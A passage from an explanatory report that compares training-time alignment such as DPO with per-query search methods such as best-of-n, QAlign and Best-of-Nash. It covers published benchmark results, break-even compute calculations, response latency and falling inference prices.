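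Dierking and colleagues propose a correction. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from that mix. If p is the share that a perspective has under π* and q is its share in the developer's mix, its new share is proportional to

p^(1−a)·q^a

where a rises from 0 towards 1 as the penalty gets stronger. Within each perspective, the relative probabilities of the responses stay the same. If π* is blunt 88% of the time, the developer wants an even split and a is 0.5, the model becomes blunt 73% of the time. In a preliminary test on Llama 3 8B, a practical version of the method increased reward on one dimension of values while moving another closer to its intended mix.

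A representative mix doesn't match answers to individual users. In the example, a model that is always blunt satisfies 55% of users. One that is blunt 55% of the time satisfies 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, because its choice doesn't depend on who is asking. The mix keeps the minority's view visible, which may matter more than the 4.5 points lost on a contested political question. To satisfy both groups, the system needs information about which answer each user prefers.

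An operator who knows a user's preference can state it in the prompt, if the model is still steerable. Another option is to train a small adapter, such as a LoRA, for each group and load the right one for each user. This is still amortized alignment, but it doesn't force one policy on everyone. Each adapter needs its own data and tests, and even a small one can be unsafe. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

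With best-of-n, the operator can keep one policy and score its candidates with a different reward model for each group, but the policy still has to produce answers each group wants. If the trained policy gives blunt answers 88% of the time, 16 samples will include at least one gentle answer 87% of the time. If it gives blunt answers 98% of the time, they will include one only about a quarter of the time, so a user who wants a gentle answer usually can't get one, however good the reward model is.

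## Measured comparisons and the break-even point

A developer choosing between training and per-query search needs to know which gives better answers and which costs less at the expected number of queries. A comparison of quality is clear only if both methods start from the same model and learn from the same preferences. Otherwise, one method may win because it had a better model or better data. Few published comparisons meet this standard, and many of them test mathematics more thoroughly than values.

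### Training and search from the same starting point

Faria and Smith ran one of the most closely matched tests. They used Tülu 3, a family of models whose makers released the training data, the code and a checkpoint from each training stage. Both methods started from the 8-billion-parameter checkpoint that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. DPO trained this model further on 271,000 preference pairs, while QAlign repeatedly revised the starting model's responses, guided by an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same preference data.

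Each side produced 1,024 responses per question and chose its final answer by agreement among them. QAlign generates about half as much text for the same number of responses but also runs the reward model, so the two sides used about the same amount of computation. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected subset of MMLU.

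| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, best-of-n | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Starting model, weighted vote | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Starting model, majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| DPO model, majority vote | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| Starting model, QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |

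QAlign's average was 1.5 points above the DPO model's, and most of that lead came from TruthfulQA. Without TruthfulQA, QAlign averaged 70.9% and the DPO model 70.7%. QAlign led by 2.2 points on MATH500, but that is 11 problems out of 500 and could be due to chance. The DPO model led on the other three tests by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

TruthfulQA is the closest of the five to a test of values because it concerns honesty. Its multiple-choice format tests whether a model can pick out the true statement, not whether it would mislead a user. The fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 did better on honesty in Hu and colleagues' steering tests.

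Most of the improvement in the table came from voting. The paper reports that QAlign raised average accuracy by 57% relative to a single response, which implies that one response from the starting model averages about 43%. A majority vote raised this to 62.3% without further preference data. Compared with that vote, DPO added 3.3 points and QAlign added 4.8. Best-of-n did worse than a plain vote because it over-optimized at 1,024 draws, so its score here is weak evidence of how best-of-16 would perform.

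The table also leaves out DPO with one response per question. This way of using DPO takes the least compute, and it is the main economic reason to train a model at all. In Faria and Smith's plots, the DPO model starts with fewer errors at small budgets and levels off sooner, which suggests that training is the better choice for a developer who can generate only a few responses per query.

### Unfamiliar problems

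In another experiment, Faria and Smith tested how changing the problems affects the per-query methods. They trained a reward model on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, then generated 4,096 solutions per problem with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GSM-Symbolic rewrites GSM8K problems with different numbers and irrelevant extra clauses. On these rewritten problems, best-of-n and weighted voting lost more accuracy than majority voting, which doesn't use the reward model. QAlign matched majority voting once it had enough compute.

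QAlign therefore tolerated an unreliable reward model, but using the reward model was no better than taking a simple vote. The experiment included no fine-tuned policy, so it doesn't show whether training or search works better on unfamiliar problems.

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) makes a direct comparison. In its training method, CU-DPO, a model solves each of 450 mathematics problems with eight strategies, such as working backwards or checking the answer numerically, and a judge model scores each solution between 0 and 1. DPO then trains the model to prefer the best strategy for each problem, and then to prefer better solutions within a strategy. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Some of the training problems came from DeepMath and HARDMath2 and none came from GSM8K, but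 none of the test problems were used in training.

| Method | Inference cost | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, greedy decoding | 1× | 64.2 | 42.1 | 69.8 |
| Ordinary DPO | 1× | 65.3 | 43.2 | 70.9 |
| Best-of-8 | 8× | 67.8 | 46.2 | 73.6 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 8× | 68.9 | 47.4 | 74.5 |
| CU-DPO | 1× | 69.8 | 48.7 | 73.1 |

The trained model beat both forms of repeated sampling on familiar kinds of problem, using an eighth of the inference compute, but repeated sampling did better on GSM8K. Qwen3 8B and Gemma-2 9B showed the same pattern. On GSM8K, the vote scored 71.0% and CU-DPO 68.9% with Qwen3 8B, and 57.6% and 56.8% with Gemma-2 9B. Mohsin and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, which moves a model towards its training problems, while repeated sampling uses the original model.

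The differences are small, though. Each test set has 150 problems, so one percentage point is one or two problems. Elsewhere the paper gives CU-DPO a slightly lower score on GSM8K for two of the models, which would widen the gap. All three trained models still beat their own starting points on GSM8K, so the training carried over to some extent. Nobody tried a majority vote with the trained model, which might have beaten every method in the table.

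Outside mathematics, the trained models roughly matched best-of-8. On the HumanEval programming tasks, DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.2% after CU-DPO and 79.8% with best-of-8, while Qwen3 solved 77.4% and 77.1%, respectively. On a test of everyday causal reasoning, best-of-8 scored less than a point higher for both models.

### Helpfulness and safety

Ordinary best-of-n ranks responses by a single score, but a group's preferences may not fit any ranking. Suppose three equal groups of users rank three responses as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two-thirds of the users then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) handles such cases with a method called Best-of-Nash. The method generates n responses and has a preference model compare every pair. It then finds a lottery over the responses, with odds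 set so that no single response is expected to beat the lottery's pick more than half the time. In the example, each response gets a one-third chance.

With 64 responses per prompt, Best-of-Nash raised the win rate of a Llama 3 8B model from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries of Reddit posts, close to that of a DPO-trained version of the same model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged each summary against a reference answer, in both orders. The gains were larger on two tests of general assistance, from 44.1% to 68.8% and from 23.9% to 48.8%. Hosseini and colleagues left DPO out of those comparisons because the DPO model had been trained on both datasets. The summary comparison holds the starting model constant, but the DPO model and the preference model may have learned from different data. It also used only 100 prompts, too few to detect a gap of a few points.

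A smaller experiment controlled for more by starting both fine-tuning and search from Qwen3-0.6B and using the same 8-billion-parameter preference model for both. The starting model's win rate was 34.2%, compared with 41.5% after fine-tuning and 50.5% with Best-of-Nash search. However, fine-tuning made only one pass through the data. Search also ran the preference model, which is 13 times the size of the policy, on every query, while the fine-tuned model answered without it. Hosseini and colleagues limit their conclusion to this model size and training budget, and add that fine-tuning remains necessary when the starting model almost never gives a good response.

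Safety adds a second objective, because the most helpful response to a dangerous request may also be the most harmful. Safe RLHF trains a policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a set limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply the same limit at run time by scoring each candidate as

r(x,y) − λ·c(x,y)

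where r is a reward for helpfulness, c is a cost for harm, and λ sets how heavily harm counts. Suppose one response has r = 3 and c = 4, and another has r = 1 and c = 0. With λ = 0.4, the harmful response wins by 1.4 to 1. With λ = 0.6, it loses by 0.6 to 1. Under the target distribution for this score, a higher λ never raises the expected harm. The developer can therefore find the smallest λ that meets the limit with a binary search on a small set of prompts.

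The researchers compared best-of-n using this score with two fine-tuning methods, Safe RLHF and SafeDPO. They used 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models and 1,024 prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset, which had also supplied the preferences for the reward and cost models. For Llama, Safe RLHF gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness, whether the judge was GPT-4o-mini or a pair of separate reward and cost models. The separate models rated best-of-n more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two methods about equally.

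The measured effect of λ depended on the kind of judge. The scoring models rated best-of-n as highly harmful at λ = 0 and much better at the calibrated value of 0.6. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were almost the same at both values. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models, so Chittepu and colleagues argue that it treated the two as a single quality. This is plausible, but it means the evidence for calibrating λ comes only from other trained scorers.

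Results also depend heavily on which per-query method is tested. *LLMdoctor* (2026) compares DPO with five methods that steer a model during generation, using HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about being helpful and harmless. GPT-4o judged the responses, and a tie counted as half a win.

| Run-time method | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| ARGS | 26% |
| Transfer-Q | 33% |
| CARDS | 42% |
| GenARM | 52% |
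| LLMdoctor | 61% |

Most of these papers introduce a method and report that it outperforms the alternatives, but researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. The exception is Chittepu and colleagues' paper, which proposes a per-query method and finds that full fine-tuning still does better. Its safety result is therefore more credible than one favoring its own method would have been. However, the models had only 3 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for much larger ones.

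### Calculating the break-even volume

Suppose a trained policy and a per-query method give equally good answers. Training has a cost at the start, and each query then costs less. The total costs are equal after Q queries when

training cost + Q·(amortized cost) = Q·(per-query cost)

Here the amortized cost is what the trained policy spends on one query, and the per-query cost is what the search spends on one. Solving for Q gives the break-even volume:

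Q = training cost / (per-query cost − amortized cost)

Faria and Smith put the cost of the DPO run at about 1.75×10^19 arithmetic operations. The rest of the calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The policy and the reward model each have 8 billion parameters.
- Every response is 300 tokens long, and each model uses 2 operations per parameter for each token.
- The trained policy gives one response and doesn't use the reward model.
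- An operation costs the same in training and at run time, and reading the prompt costs nothing.
- The reward model already exists.

One plain response then takes 300 × 2 × 8 billion, or 4.8×10^12 operations. Best-of-16 generates 16 responses and scores all of them, which takes 32 times as many operations, or about 1.5×10^14. A 1,024-step QAlign run generates about 154,000 tokens and scores them, which takes about 4.9×10^15.

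| Per-query method | Operations per query | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| Any method that doubles the cost of a plain response | 9.6×10^12 | 3.6 million |
| Best-of-4 | 3.8×10^13 | 521,000 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.5×10^14 | 118,000 |
| Best-of-64 | 6.1×10^14 | 29,000 |
| QAlign, 1,024 steps | 4.9×10^15 | 3,600 |
| Best-of-Nash, 64 responses | 2.0×10^16 | 900 |

A service that answers a million queries a day would pass the break-even volume for best-of-16 in under three hours, but a researcher with a few hundred questions would never reach break-even, even for QAlign. Best-of-Nash takes a lot of computation because 64 responses make 2,016 pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter preference model has to process both responses in each pair. Hosseini and colleagues got similar results on summaries with a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model. Using a model of that size would cut the computation to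 about 1.3×10^15 operations and raise the break-even volume to about 14,000 queries.

The assumption of equal quality matters most for QAlign. No one has shown that a single response from the DPO model is as good as QAlign's answer after 1,024 steps. In Faria and Smith's comparison, the DPO model needed a vote among 1,024 responses to come close. That vote also takes about 4.9×10^15 operations, so training saves almost no computation per query. A developer who wants that accuracy on mathematics should expect to generate many responses per query with either method.

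### The model's size cancels out

The break-even volume doesn't depend on the size of the model, provided the reward model grows along with the policy. DPO uses roughly 8 operations per parameter for each training token: 6 to update the policy and 2 to run the reference policy. The parameter count then appears in both the training cost and the cost per query, so it cancels:

Q = 4 × (training tokens) / (extra tokens processed per query)

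The Tülu run used as much compute as training on about 273 million tokens in this way. Best-of-16 generates 4,800 tokens and scores the same number, so it processes 9,300 more tokens than a plain response of 300 tokens. Multiplying 273 million by four and dividing by 9,300 gives the same break-even point of 118,000 queries, for a model of any size.

The formula also shows why training on a small, well-chosen dataset breaks even sooner. Mohsin and colleagues trained on 5,830 pairs, or 11,660 responses. If these were as long as the responses at run time and the model saw each of them once, training would take as much compute as generating about 47,000 responses. Best-of-8 generates seven more responses per query than the trained model does, so training would break even after about 6,700 queries. This estimate excludes the compute for producing and scoring the training solutions. The trained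 model was also more accurate than best-of-8 on familiar mathematics problems.

Longer responses lower the break-even volume if the training cost stays the same. For a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per response, best-of-16 then costs more than training after about 3,500 queries. If the training responses lengthen in the same proportion, the break-even volume doesn't change.

### Data, reward models and changing values

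Best-of-n needs a reward model and DPO doesn't, so a developer who has to train one should subtract the compute this takes from DPO's training compute. Training a reward model of the same size on the same pairs takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, or three-quarters of the DPO run. Subtracting this lowers the break-even volume for best-of-16 from 118,000 to about 29,000. RLHF also needs a reward model, so the compute for training it cancels out in a comparison with best-of-n. Using a smaller reward model, with 0.4 billion parameters, reduces the compute needed to run best-of-n and raises the break-even volume to about 231,000.

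Human data can cost far more than computing. Suppose each preference pair costs a dollar to collect, so that 271,000 pairs cost $271,000. A chip that performs 4×10^14 operations per second and rents for $3 an hour would finish the DPO run in about 12 hours, for less than $40. Both methods normally need the preference data, DPO to train the policy and best-of-16 to train the reward model, so this cost cancels too. But it doesn't cancel for a developer who can download a suitable reward model for free and would have to collect new data for DPO. The extra computing for best-of-16 costs about $0.0003 per query at those prices, so the developer would break even near 870 million queries.

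An operation usually costs more at run time than in training, because a model generates text one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip idle unless the operator processes many requests together. If a run-time operation cost three times as much as a training operation, the break-even volume for best-of-16 would fall to about 39,000.

When values change often, the developer has to reach the break-even volume before each change. A company that retrains its model every month needs 118,000 queries a month before training costs less than best-of-16. If groups of users want different values, each group has to reach that volume too. If 1,000 groups each send 10,000 queries, the total is 10 million, but no group reaches 118,000. Training a separate policy for each group would then cost more than best-of-16, though still less than a 1,024-step QAlign run for each query.

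Chittepu and colleagues cite the need to retrain repeatedly for new applications, user groups and safety requirements as a reason to align at run time. In their method, a developer who wants a stricter limit on harm only has to recalculate λ. But a change in what counts as harmful may require training a new cost model. Per-query alignment therefore has an advantage only when the change needs no new training.

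None of these figures includes the cost of testing a retrained model for side effects, which also recurs with every revision and raises the break-even volume.

### Waiting time

Two methods that use the same amount of computation can take very different amounts of time to respond. Suppose a model generates 100 tokens per second. A plain 300-token response takes 3 seconds, and best-of-16 takes slightly longer if all the responses are generated in parallel. The steps of a single 1,024-step QAlign chain have to run one after another, so its 154,000 tokens take about 26 minutes. That delay is acceptable for overnight jobs but too long for a conversation.

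Methods built for safety tend to be faster. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) presents one that mixes a small safety-tuned model's predictions into the first tokens of a larger model's response. It also measured how much several methods slowed 8-billion-parameter models on harmful requests. The figure for RAIN comes instead from the paper that introduced RAIN.

| Method | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| ALIGNBEAM, one candidate | about 2× |
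| Hard prefix | 2.4–3.2× |
| RAIN | 3.8–4.4× |
| LlamaGuard on responses, three candidates | 3.9–5.5× |

These slowdowns would turn a 3-second answer into a 6- to 16-second one. A developer can set a maximum waiting time and rule out any method too slow to meet it, however low its total cost, before calculating the break-even volume. The developer then has to choose among faster searches and training.

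### Falling prices

Roodman and Bye (2026), working with the research group Epoch AI, estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives the same trend as a fall of about 47% per quarter since 2023, across five tests of mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold annual fall. Estimates vary widely with the test. The same paper cites earlier work that found costs fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 and 3.2-fold on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition.

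If training becomes cheaper at the same rate, such a fall doesn't favor searching at each query, even though the computing cost of search recurs. The top and bottom of the break-even formula shrink by the same factor, so the result stays at 118,000. The amount of money at stake does shrink, so a developer with modest traffic may stop caring which method is cheaper and choose on quality or convenience.

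The cost of training and the cost of a query may not fall at the same rate. Epoch AI's estimate covers the cost of running models, not of training them. If the cost of a query fell 13-fold in a year and the cost of the training run only 5-fold, the break-even volume for best-of-16 would rise to about 306,000. There is no reason to expect the price of human judgments to follow the price of chips, so if a developer has to buy preference data only for training, the break-even volume would rise almost as fast as computing gets cheaper.

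Developers may also spend the savings on longer searches. If both costs fall 13-fold and a developer keeps the same budget per query, best-of-16 becomes best-of-208. The search then costs much more relative to the training run, so the break-even volume drops to about 8,800. Over-optimization may cancel the benefit of the extra draws.
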